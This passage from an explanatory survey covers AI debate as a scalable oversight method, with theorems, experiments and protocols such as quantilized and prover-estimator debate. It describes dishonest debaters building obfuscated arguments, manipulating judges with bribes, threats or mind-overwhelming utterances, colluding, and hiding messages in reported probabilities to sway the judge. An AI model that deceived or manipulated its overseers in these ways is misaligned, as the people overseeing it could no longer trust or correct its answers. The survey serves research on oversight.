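
The rightful winner now needs just one highlighted move that beats all of its opponent's highlighted moves. Suppose it has ten highlighted moves and its opponent has one. Each of the ten has an even chance of beating that one, so they all fail with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the opponent has two, each of the ten beats both with probability ¼, so they all fail with probability (¾)¹⁰, or 5.6%. If the rightful winner has X highlighted moves and its opponent has Y, all X fail with probability (1 − 2^−Y)^X.

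Averaging this formula over the random highlighting gives a limit on the error. The table gives this limit for a principal who highlights each move with probability 0.01. The last column is for a simpler rule, in which the principal ranks all the moves at random and the higher-ranked move wins.

| Moves open to the rightful loser | Moves open to the rightful winner | Limit on error with highlighting | Error with random ranking |
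|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

With highlighting, the lowest achievable error falls faster than any fixed power of the ratio between the two sides' moves, while with random ranking it falls only in proportion to that ratio. The advantage of ranking is that a debater can play its highest-ranked move without knowing what its opponent could do. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that when debaters lack this knowledge, no rule can do better than a proportional decline in every game.

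The politician can increase the ratio between the two economists' available arguments by asking for several supporting cases at once. If one economist has 32 cases and the other has 8, the ratio is 4 to 1. But there are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and 70 ways to choose four from 8, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Heckett and Conitzer show that the politician can then pick the right economist with an error of at most 0.0035%.

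All of this depends on the right side having more available moves. Under random ranking, a side that should win but has 100 moves against 1,000 would lose 91% of the time. The rule measures how many arguments each side has, not how good they are, so a sound plan with one decisive argument could lose to a poor plan with many weak ones. Lies outnumbering truths is less of a concern here because the politician checks every example, but a poor plan can still have many true facts in its favour.

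The rules would also be hard to use. The table for the two economists has about 65 million rows and as many columns, and the debaters would have to find good moves in it. Heckett and Conitzer leave open when debaters would respond well to a compressed description of such a table. In a debate with several turns, the principal cannot enforce every table, because it never sees how a debater would have replied to moves that nobody made.

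### Strong enough to argue, too weak to manipulate

In both models, the debaters can only present facts that the judge can check. A very capable debater might have other options. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, worries about more extreme utterances she calls "Lovecraftian", which attack a person's mind so effectively that the person stops reasoning.

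Kosoy's remedy is quantilization, in which a debater picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of statements, such as those human debaters would make, instead of looking for the statement most likely to win. She assumes that a statement's true value is its value according to the judge's ruling minus an unknown cost, and that the average cost under the trusted distribution is bounded.

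A debater that chooses from the top thousandth of trusted statements makes any given statement at most a thousand times more likely, so the average harm rises at most a thousandfold. If one in a billion trusted statements would overwhelm the judge, then at most one in a million of the debater's statements would. If the debater chose from the top billionth instead, all of its statements could overwhelm the judge.

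This calculation limits the harm but does not show that the debaters will find good arguments. For that, Kosoy assumes that it is harder to produce a bad answer that survives an opponent pointing out all its flaws than a good answer that can be defended. If she is right, both competitiveness assumptions hold in a range of settings where debaters are strong enough to find good answers but too weak to find bad ones that win. This guarantee is informal and depends on her assumption.

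Whether the range exists depends on how rare the two kinds of answer are. Suppose one trusted answer in a million is good and defensible, one in a trillion is manipulative, and the judge prefers manipulative answers to good ones and good ones to the rest. A debater choosing from the top millionth would then almost always give a good answer, and would manipulate the judge about one time in a million. If instead good answers are one in a trillion and manipulative ones are one in ten billion, manipulative answers outnumber good ones by a hundred to one at the top of the distribution, so no setting works.

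Kosoy is optimistic mainly because people seem unable to design Lovecraftian utterances, and will probably remain so for the foreseeable future. If solving the alignment problem is harder than designing one, she thinks the situation is hopeless anyway. She adds that nobody looking for plans to reduce AI risk worries about stumbling on a deceptive plan that would survive scrutiny, and that it is hard to imagine people writing one even on purpose.

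These reasons support trusting debaters of roughly human strength more strongly than debaters that search well beyond what people can do, though debate would be most useful with the stronger debaters. Imitating human debaters is the most reassuring source of trusted statements, but Kosoy concedes that predicting such rich output may be infeasible. Her alternatives are a uniform distribution and one that favours statements a short, fast program could generate.

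### Finding the setting by debate

Nobody knows in advance where the safe range lies, so Kosoy proposes to find it step by step. The designers list settings from very weak to very strong, close enough together that they are unlikely to skip the safe range. At each setting, the debaters argue about whether the designers should move to the next one. The designers continue until the answer changes from yes to no, and then use that setting for the question they care about. To save time, they could train a model to predict the verdicts, which is easier than predicting everything a human debater would say.

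Kosoy argues that her assumption also covers these debates about settings. Once the debaters are strong enough, the one arguing for stopping can win by presenting a plan for reducing AI risk that is better than continuing. This is ingenious, but a wrong "yes" is hard to undo, because it moves the debaters beyond the safe range and they may then persuade the judge to keep going. A wrong "no" is easier to correct, though it leaves the debaters too weak to be useful.

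A critic objected that calibrating this one number does not address the main difficulties, which are choosing the trusted distribution and the measure of success and being able to correct them later. The critic preferred to extend the trusted distribution through debates near the edge of the familiar range. Kosoy replied that the judge's ruling is a well-defined measure of success and that she had concrete proposals for the distribution, whereas the number was hard to determine. But a well-defined ruling can still be wrong, so her reply does not fully answer the critic. Kosoy also notes that quantilized debate is not exactly zero-sum, so designers would have to prevent the debaters from cooperating.

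In a 2019 comment, she made the broader claim that a single AI can do the work of several. If we can prove that a protocol with many AIs is safe and effective under certain assumptions, we could build one AI that makes the same assumptions. It would infer that simulating the protocol leads to a good outcome, and would do something else only if it expected a better one.

In Kosoy's scheme, an AI learns what a person values by giving advice and watching whether the person's behaviour changes permanently. Restricting the AI to advice that a human might give offers some protection, but the AI could still present only the arguments for one side. She therefore has the AI assume that the person would act almost optimally after hearing two debaters, at least one of whom gives optimal advice. No debate has to take place, but the scheme still relies on the assumption that an honest debater can prevail,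 now as one of the AI's beliefs about people. If that belief is false, the single AI will make the same mistakes the debaters would have made.

### The 2018 digit game

In the earliest experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues showed two debaters an image of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One debater claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing bright pixels, up to a total of four or six, and the judge, a small neural network, chose between the two claims. The researchers had trained the network on randomly chosen pixels and did not change it afterwards. The debaters planned their moves with a search program that could query the judge.

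With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies, apart from some averaging to reduce noise in the search. Without that commitment, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

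The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that this was because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. As in the trip example, the honest debater lacked the argument it needed, since it could not disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could speak freely but reveal only one pixel. One might say that a small rectangle contained the cat's green eye, and the other that the green was a blade of grass. The first could reply that grass would also be green above or below the rectangle. They continued until they disagreed about a single pixel. The researchers found lying extremely difficult, though they ran no formal trial.

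The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels, not with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. It therefore could not show whether the improvement came from having an opponent.

### The 2026 version

In 2026, other researchers rebuilt the game with this comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. In consultancy, the proposer named a class and chose all four cells. In debate, the proposer named a class and chose two cells, while a challenger chose the other two to lower the judge's confidence in that class. A program, rather than neural networks, computed the debaters' best moves exactly by working through every possible game.

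The experiments used digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, along with a "whitened" version of each set, adjusted so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance. The table gives the percentage of images on which the proposer named the correct class when the judge was trained on random cells and then kept fixed. In debate, the players took turns choosing one cell at a time. The "random cells" column averages the judge's outputs over every choice of four cells, and the last column is for a classifier that saw the full image.

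| Images | Consultancy | Debate | Random cells, averaged | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.4 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 99.2 |
| Digits, whitened | 72.0 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | 72.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 50.6 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.1 | 70.9 |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.4 | 69.6 |

Debate beat consultancy on every set, by up to 23 percentage points. But it did about as well as averaging over random cells, which requires no opponent and no skill in choosing evidence. The researchers concluded that the challenger mostly kept the proposer away from the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge.

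The judge erred because convincing evidence was available for wrong answers as well as right ones. Poorly trained debaters cannot explain the errors, because the play was exact and η was therefore zero. A shortage of good evidence cannot explain them either. When a helper chose the four cells that best supported the full-image classifier's answer, the judge came within about two percentage points of that classifier's accuracy on every set.

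The researchers then varied the players' strength by quantilization, letting them choose at random among their best few options. As the consultant grew stronger, the rate at which it named the correct class fell by a total of 3 to 23 points, depending on the images. Debate stayed roughly level, and even at its best setting it beat the average over random cells by less than 3 points.

The judge's own accuracy under consultancy, by contrast, rose and then fell on five of the six sets. It rose as the consultant learned to choose informative cells and fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. This is the kind of range that Kosoy needs, although the trusted distribution was unusually helpful here, because four random cells often reveal something about a digit, while a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

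### Judges that know how the evidence was chosen

Like the judge in feature debate, a judge trained on random cells fails to account for someone having selected the evidence. The 2026 researchers therefore trained new judges on the cells that the players chose, updating the judge after each round of play. They also gave the judge the class named by the proposer as input. Exact play would have been too slow, so each method searched 1,296 possibilities per image.

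The advantage of debate disappeared. On digits, the proposer named the correct class 94.4% of the time under consultancy and at most 94.1% under debate. On whitened clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. The judges had learned to accept the proposer's claim almost every time, but they penalised detectable lies enough that the proposer usually did better by telling the truth. Debates in which the players alternated single cells did worse, at about 88% to 89% on digits, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

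Irving and colleagues deliberately avoided training the judge alongside the debaters. Such training uses the correct answers, which people would lack when they needed debate, so the 2026 judges are not a good model of human supervision. They do help explain the results with fixed judges, however. If the challenger had been supplying something that no judge could get from a lone proposer, its benefit should have survived the training. Most of the benefit seems to have come from protecting a naive judge, which may still be valuable, since human judges can be naive too.

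The experiment also exposed a problem with one scoring rule. When the challenger also had to name a class, it often chose the same one as the proposer. Both then received a payoff of zero whatever the judge saw, so neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. Judges who had to identify the digit from the cells alone fell to about 58% accuracy, roughly what random cells would give. The researchers solved this by having the challenger name its class only after all the cells were visible.

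Finally, the researchers let the players attach a one-bit message to each cell, as a minimal form of argument. The players used the messages mostly to repeat the proposer's claim, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that arguments can add little in this kind of task. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the visible evidence. Debaters can contribute more when the judge can see the evidence but lacks the computing power to work out what follows from it.

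## Proofs about debaters with limited computing power

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It precisely models debates in which everyone sees the whole question but the debaters can compute far more than the judge. The earliest theorem about debate assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so both competitiveness assumptions hold automatically. When their computing power is limited, the second assumption in particular is much harder to justify.

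### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). On its own, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If a proposer gives it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. If a challenger may then reply, it can settle questions of the form "is there a proposal that survives every objection?" Each further turn allows the question to contain one more "is there" or "for every".

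When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The proof is short because a textbook theorem states that every PSPACE problem has this alternating form, with a final condition that a polynomial-time judge can check.

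To see why the judge needs only one path, imagine a debate of 40 turns with two possible moves at each turn. The tree of possible debates has about 1.1 trillion end points, and the judge sees only one of them. Mark each end point with the debater who would win there, then work backwards. Mark each earlier position with the debater whose turn it is if at least one move leads to a position marked for that debater, and with the opponent otherwise. The rules ensure that the starting position is marked for the proposer exactly when the claim is true. The debater marked there can win whatever the other side does, by always moving to a position with their own mark.

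A debater that knows all the marks never loses when it is on the right side, so α and β are both zero. But the theorem assumes that the debaters know the marks. A debater that examined a million end points per second would need about 13 days to mark this tree. With 100 turns instead of 40, it would need about 40 million billion years.

Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They and others hoped that trained models would have shortcuts for finding the right moves.

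### Debates between people at OpenAI

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in every role. Debaters who understood a physics problem stood in for advanced AI, and the judges found the problem confusing. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Each made a case and attacked the other's, so each was both a proposer and a challenger. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

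Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore added structure. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with only one of those objections. Whoever won the final, very narrow round won the whole debate.

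The new format exposed a problem with ambiguous words. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and air together, which doesn't increase and which determines whether the water spills. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true.

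The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which step is now under attack, so it cannot adapt its answer. If it answers consistently, the honest debater knows which step to attack. If its answers conflict, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People cannot be copied, so the human version relied on replaying the debate from an earlier point when an answer surprised the other side. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger.

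Another remaining problem showed up when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

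By December 2020 the team had a general method for constructing such obfuscated arguments, described in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts this claim and that its answer follows from it, then defends both assertions in the same way. After many repetitions, either it is defending something true or it has assumed so many falsehoods that the wrong answer follows easily.

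As far as the researchers could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence was a set of argument trees they had built and examined themselves. A reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, and the answer was "not systematically". The trials therefore show that the problem arises in ordinary reasoning, but not how often a capable challenger would fail.

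### A false claim whose error nobody can find

Suppose N is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and the proposer claims N is prime. The proposer divides the possible values of N's smaller factor into 1,000 blocks, each about equally likely to contain it. For each block, it makes a subclaim that the block contains no factor of N. If all 1,000 subclaims were true, N would be prime, but exactly one is false.

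The challenger knows the proposer is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But to find the false subclaim, it would have to make progress on factoring N, which no publicly known method can do in feasible time for a number this large. The proposer doesn't know which subclaim is false either, and doesn't need to.

The challenger can only guess, with one chance in 1,000 of choosing the right block. The proposer then divides that block into 1,000 smaller ones and the challenger guesses again, and this repeats until the judge has a single number to check. The chance β that a bad proposal survives the challenger's best reply is therefore at least 0.999. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.02, the formula for the limit on bad actions gives 90, so there is no guarantee.

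Factoring is only an illustration, and *Debate update* says this particular argument probably would not fool a judge. The challenger could explain that mistakes in a proof about prime numbers are much easier to find than factors, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence than a failure to find factors. In the physics debates, the researchers could not find such a difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

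A version based on formal logic works for any false claim F. A debater chooses a statement A whose truth is hard to determine, and argues for F from the subclaims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. *Debate update* shows how to keep splitting the subclaims so that exactly one of the resulting claims is always false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and twenty produce more than a million.

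The judge could do the opposite and reject any long argument if the challenger insists that it contains a flaw somewhere. This defeats obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can be long and fragile too. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics questions, each tree had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A dishonest challenger can say that such an argument contains a mistake they can't locate, just as an honest challenger does about an obfuscated argument.

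So the rule that preserves challenger competitiveness eliminates proposer competitiveness. If every good argument on a question is long, and the judge accepts long unrefuted arguments a fraction x of the time, then β is about x and α is about 1 − x. They again add up to 1, so there is no guarantee.

Checking subclaims at random helps only if the judge checks most of them. With one false subclaim among 1,000, the judge has to check 900 to have a 90% chance of finding it. *Debate update* concludes that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. This is a severe limit, because experts are confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable number of steps.

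### A protocol that honest debaters can afford

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras accept that limit and try to save human time. They want honest debaters to need little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also want the judge to need only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the solution is.

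The proposer carries out a procedure that everyone has agreed on in advance. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model has to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and run a particular statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so the full procedure could require a very large number of human opinions. The model predicts these opinions instead of collecting them.

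If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate would be simple. The proposer would write out all T steps of the procedure, the challenger would point to a step it thought was wrong, and the judge would check that step by asking a person at most one question. Because the procedure is fixed and short enough for the challenger to repeat, an honest challenger could find any error, and the proposer could not hide one in an argument of its own design.

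But people disagree, so the correct result of a step may be a probability. The full protocol handles each step as follows:

1. The proposer states the probability that the answer to this step is yes, given the results so far.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, they record a yes, and otherwise a no.
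3. The challenger may stop the debate if it thinks the proposer has broken the rules.
4. If the challenger stops the debate, the judge collects many human answers to this one question. The challenger wins if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability, and the proposer wins if it is close enough.

If the challenger never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

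Suppose the proposer gives a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. The debaters' numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3, and they keep the fractional part, 0.3. That is below 0.75, so they record a flaw and discard the study. The result is random as long as either number is, so a dishonest debater cannot control it. The copies do not communicate, because a copy that knew the other number could choose its own to determine the result. If the challenger disputes the 75% figure, it stops the debate and the question goes to human raters.

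The protocol also covers cases where the proposer must come up with a plan or solution. The proposer states the solution first, and the agreed procedure is then a way to check it. An honest debater still needs a check that it can carry out in full.

### What the protocol costs

For a procedure of T steps, honest play takes on the order of K²T log T steps of computation and the judge needs on the order of K² human judgments. K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human opinion. If K stays the same as T grows, honest play takes about T log T steps and the number of human judgments is constant.

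A constant number of human answers can still be large. With K = 1, the published rules have the judge collect about 20 million answers and reject a stated probability that differs from the sampled one by 1/600 or more. The exact figure matters little, because a version of the proof that the researchers verified by computer uses different constants. But even a standard error of 1/600 requires about 90,000 yes-or-no answers when opinion is evenly divided.

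The protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so α and β can both be as high as 0.4. With η = 0.02, the upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer is then 0.73. Holding 101 debates on the same question and taking the majority answer reduces α and β to about 0.02 each and the bound to 0.06, but could require 101 times as much human work.

Only the judge's questions go to real people. When a debater needs a human opinion, it predicts one, and the theorem assumes that these predictions are very accurate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* concedes that this may overestimate the models' ability. Unlike in the 2018 design, the debates continue after training, without human judges, and users trust the proposer's output unless the challenger objects.

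### Small errors that add up

Because the judge's check tolerates small errors, a dishonest proposer could misstate every probability slightly. No single error would be large enough for the proposer to lose a challenge, but T errors together could change the verdict. The theorem therefore covers only procedures that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times δ.

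Two procedures might each ask for 1,000 independent human judgments. The first accepts a claim if a majority of the answers are yes, and its K is a little over 4 if each answer is yes with probability 0.7. The second accepts a claim only if every answer is yes. It always accepts if people are certain to say yes each time, but accepts only 37% of the time if the probability of each yes falls to 0.999. Its K is about 1,000, so the judge would need about a million times as many human answers as with K = 1.

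The protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. This excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold and people are slightly unsure about each one. The protocol can handle a chain of the same length if people always answer the same way, because the challenger can then point to a step that is plainly wrong.

The tolerance also lets a proposer hide messages in its reports, a problem that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines. Suppose the true probability at some step is 0.75. The proposer could report 0.751 to convey one hidden message and 0.749 to convey another. The challenger has no objection that would win, and the verdict is usually still correct. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A proposer can therefore influence the judge on some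 other matter while winning honestly, and neither competitiveness assumption rules this out. Holland and colleagues reduce the room for hidden messages by adding a check for errors that persist over several steps, but the check requires more work from the judge.

### How little of a debate a judge must read

If the judge's work is an ordinary calculation that involves no human opinions, the judge can inspect far less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must inspect in the question and the debate transcript.

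Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The challenger either accepts these outputs or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output is correct for those inputs. In a circuit with s gates, the gate's number takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

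The same method can shorten the judge's work. In a PSPACE debate, the judge would normally have to read the whole transcript and then do a polynomial amount of calculation. If the proposer writes out that calculation too, the judge has to check only one step of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE.

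They also prove that the judge cannot do much better. If all n bits of the question can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them, and choosing which bits to read at random lowers this minimum by at most three. They say around 20 queries are enough for a question of a million bits, but 20 is the minimum. The number the method uses depends on how much calculation the judge would otherwise have done, and 43 would be just as typical.

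These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so α and β are zero from the start. The judge needs to read only 43 bits because the challenger has already found the faulty gate among a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how this number of bits changes when the debaters have limited computing power or when the judge has to consult people about their values.

### Human judgment as a black box

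Complexity theorists have even stronger tools for checking long calculations. A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question without an opponent. For any problem whose solutions are easy to check, the prover can rewrite a solution so that the judge can get some evidence of whether it is correct by reading three randomly chosen bits. If these tools worked for human judgment, there might be little need for a challenger.

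Both of the results above fail to cover human judgment because they require a precise mathematical description of every step in the calculation, and nobody can write down the rule by which a person decides whether a study has a clear flaw. Theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. Both results are false for calculations that consult an arbitrary black box, but the 2023 protocol still works for them because the debaters compete.

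According to Irving (2025), these models all assume that some procedure with access to human judgment would give a safe answer if we ran it in full, but that doing so would take too many resources. Debate lets us skip most of the procedure's steps, but it cannot correct the procedure. The 2023 protocol allows for people who disagree with each other or give different answers on different occasions, but if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the protocol treats that mistake as the truth. The 2023 paper left open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

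### When the version people can check is too long

A model may also reach its answer by steps that no person could judge. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. It may be possible to translate each shortcut into steps people can check, but the full translation could be far too long to write.

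Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps, each of which corresponds to 1,000 steps that people can check. The full translation has a million steps. In a two-stage debate, the proposer would write out its own 1,000 steps, the challenger would pick one, and the proposer would translate only that one, writing 2,000 steps in total instead of a million.

But the challenger has to know which step to pick. The proposer can fill its working with asserted answers to questions that neither debater can solve, such as whether a block of numbers contains a factor of N. One of these answers is false, but neither debater knows which, so the challenger must either guess or check them all.

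*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to expose this bluff. The challenger multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the product. If the copy denies that there is a factor where the challenger knows there is one, the challenger can prove that the proposer makes claims it cannot support. This works only if the challenger can invent a problem along with its solution and the invented problem looks just like the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that inventing such a problem with its solution is infeasible.

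A commenter asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that a proposer that kept giving this answer to similar problems would cast doubt on its original claim, but only if someone could show that the problems were equally hard. The researchers did not know how to state that condition usefully. They were already working on a different protocol, which became prover-estimator debate.

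Li and colleagues have since proved that no protocol can avoid this difficulty while it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose each claim in an argument depends on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and the argument continues this way for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. Even if the challenger is honest and works with the judge, the two need at least 800,000 human judgments between them, real or predicted, to reach the right verdict 90% of the time. The 2023 protocol leaves nearly all of this work to the challenger, and a challenger that cannot do it will miss the error. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists must relax the black-box assumption for debate to solve a wider class of problems.

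The number is so high because a single false claim is enough to make the conclusion false. If an argument with 1,000 supporting claims failed only when at least 100 were false, 22 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding a false one.

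## Proofs for arguments that tolerate small errors

In two recent debate protocols, a challenger can defeat a false argument even when it cannot identify which claims are false. This is possible because both protocols ask the proposer for an argument whose conclusion would survive small errors in the claims that support it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in June 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave a shorter account on a forum. With the opening reward from the full paper included, the rules are roughly these:

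1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states how probable each answer is. The prover earns a small reward K, multiplied by the probability the estimator gave to its answer.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the claim itself was too high, too low or about right. If the new estimates imply a different figure, the prover gains the difference for naming the right direction and loses it for naming the wrong one. "About right" earns nothing.
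4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and this becomes the claim for the next round.
5. In the last round, the judge compares the estimator's probability with a direct human judgment.

The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's. The stakes grow each round, so one late success by the prover can outweigh all its earlier losses.

The prover is the proposer because it gives the answer and defends it, but it also chooses where to continue the dispute, which was the challenger's job in earlier protocols. The estimator is the challenger because it profits when the prover is wrong, but it never has to point to a flaw. Challenger competitiveness here means that the estimator can find probabilities that a dishonest prover cannot profitably dispute. Proposer competitiveness means that an honest prover can always find a profitable dispute when the estimator gives a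 true answer too low a probability.

Suppose the prover gives a false answer and rests it on ten subclaims that would all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, the challenger would have to pick one and be right a tenth of the time. The estimator can instead give the prover's answer a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent as long as it also assumes that exactly one subclaim is false. If the prover disputes a subclaim as underestimated and the judge checks it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover's average gain is also zero if it disputes the subclaim as overestimated.

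Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a proposed change to a program that puts all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can say that the function is probably full of bugs and probably does not work, but cannot say where the bugs are, and most likely the programmer cannot either. An honest programmer can respond with enough tests that confidence in the program's behaviour no longer depends on any single test.

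### An estimator that exists but nobody can build

For the general case, the researchers prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. They begin with an estimator that treats all answers as equally likely. If the prover can profit from disputing its estimates, they shift the estimates to remove that profit, and repeat. A standard theorem about stepwise correction limits the number of shifts.

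In the 2025 version of the proof, the finished estimator makes on the order of 4^q/δ² calls to copies of the prover, where q is the number of subclaims in each round and δ is the profit the estimator still allows. With ten subclaims and δ = 0.01, that is about ten billion calls. With 99 subclaims, 4^q alone is about 4 × 10⁵⁹. The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this holds only if q is small.

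Nobody can run the procedure either, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find it.

A commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He expected a stronger or very different prover to find arguments the estimator could not handle. So the protocol removes the need to locate flaws that neither side can find, but challenger competitiveness still depends on the estimator knowing what the prover knows.

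### What stability means

Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the prover is honest. The estimator can again estimate zero for the answer and 90% for each subclaim. The prover disputes any subclaim as underestimated and is certain to gain 0.1. This beats the estimator, but the error has shrunk from 1 in the original estimate to 0.1. If each subclaim rests on ten more, the estimator can shrink the error to 0.01 in the next round and to a millionth after six rounds.

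The opening reward K then also has to be tiny. If K were larger than what the prover can win back by exposing the error, the estimator would do better to deny the right answer and accept the small penalty. Training would have to detect a difference of about a millionth between the payoffs for honesty and dishonesty.

Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A step in an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability leads to an error of at most ρε in the conclusion's implied probability. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10.

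A majority vote is more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. To make the claim look false, the estimator must treat at least 17 of the 66 as wrong, so its average error on them is at least 17/66, or 26%. The prover can always dispute a paper with an error at least that large, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. After three such rounds, the remaining error is 1.7%. If the claim had required all 99 papers, the estimator could have reduced the remaining error to about one in a million.

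This definition uses each subclaim's marginal (overall) probability. The 2025 version used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to those before it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reported in its July 2026 revision that using conditional probabilities had caused an error in the main theorem.

The false ten-part argument shows how conditional probabilities can cause trouble. In the 2025 rules, the debaters draw an answer to each subclaim in turn, using the estimator's probabilities. If the first nine are drawn as true, the estimator's conditional probability for the tenth is zero, because exactly one has to be false. But the tenth is actually true nine times in ten, so a prover that could dispute the zero would benefit from an argument whose flaw it did not know how to find. The tenth subclaim's marginal probability stays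 at 90% whatever answers are drawn for the others.

### Which assumption stability rescues

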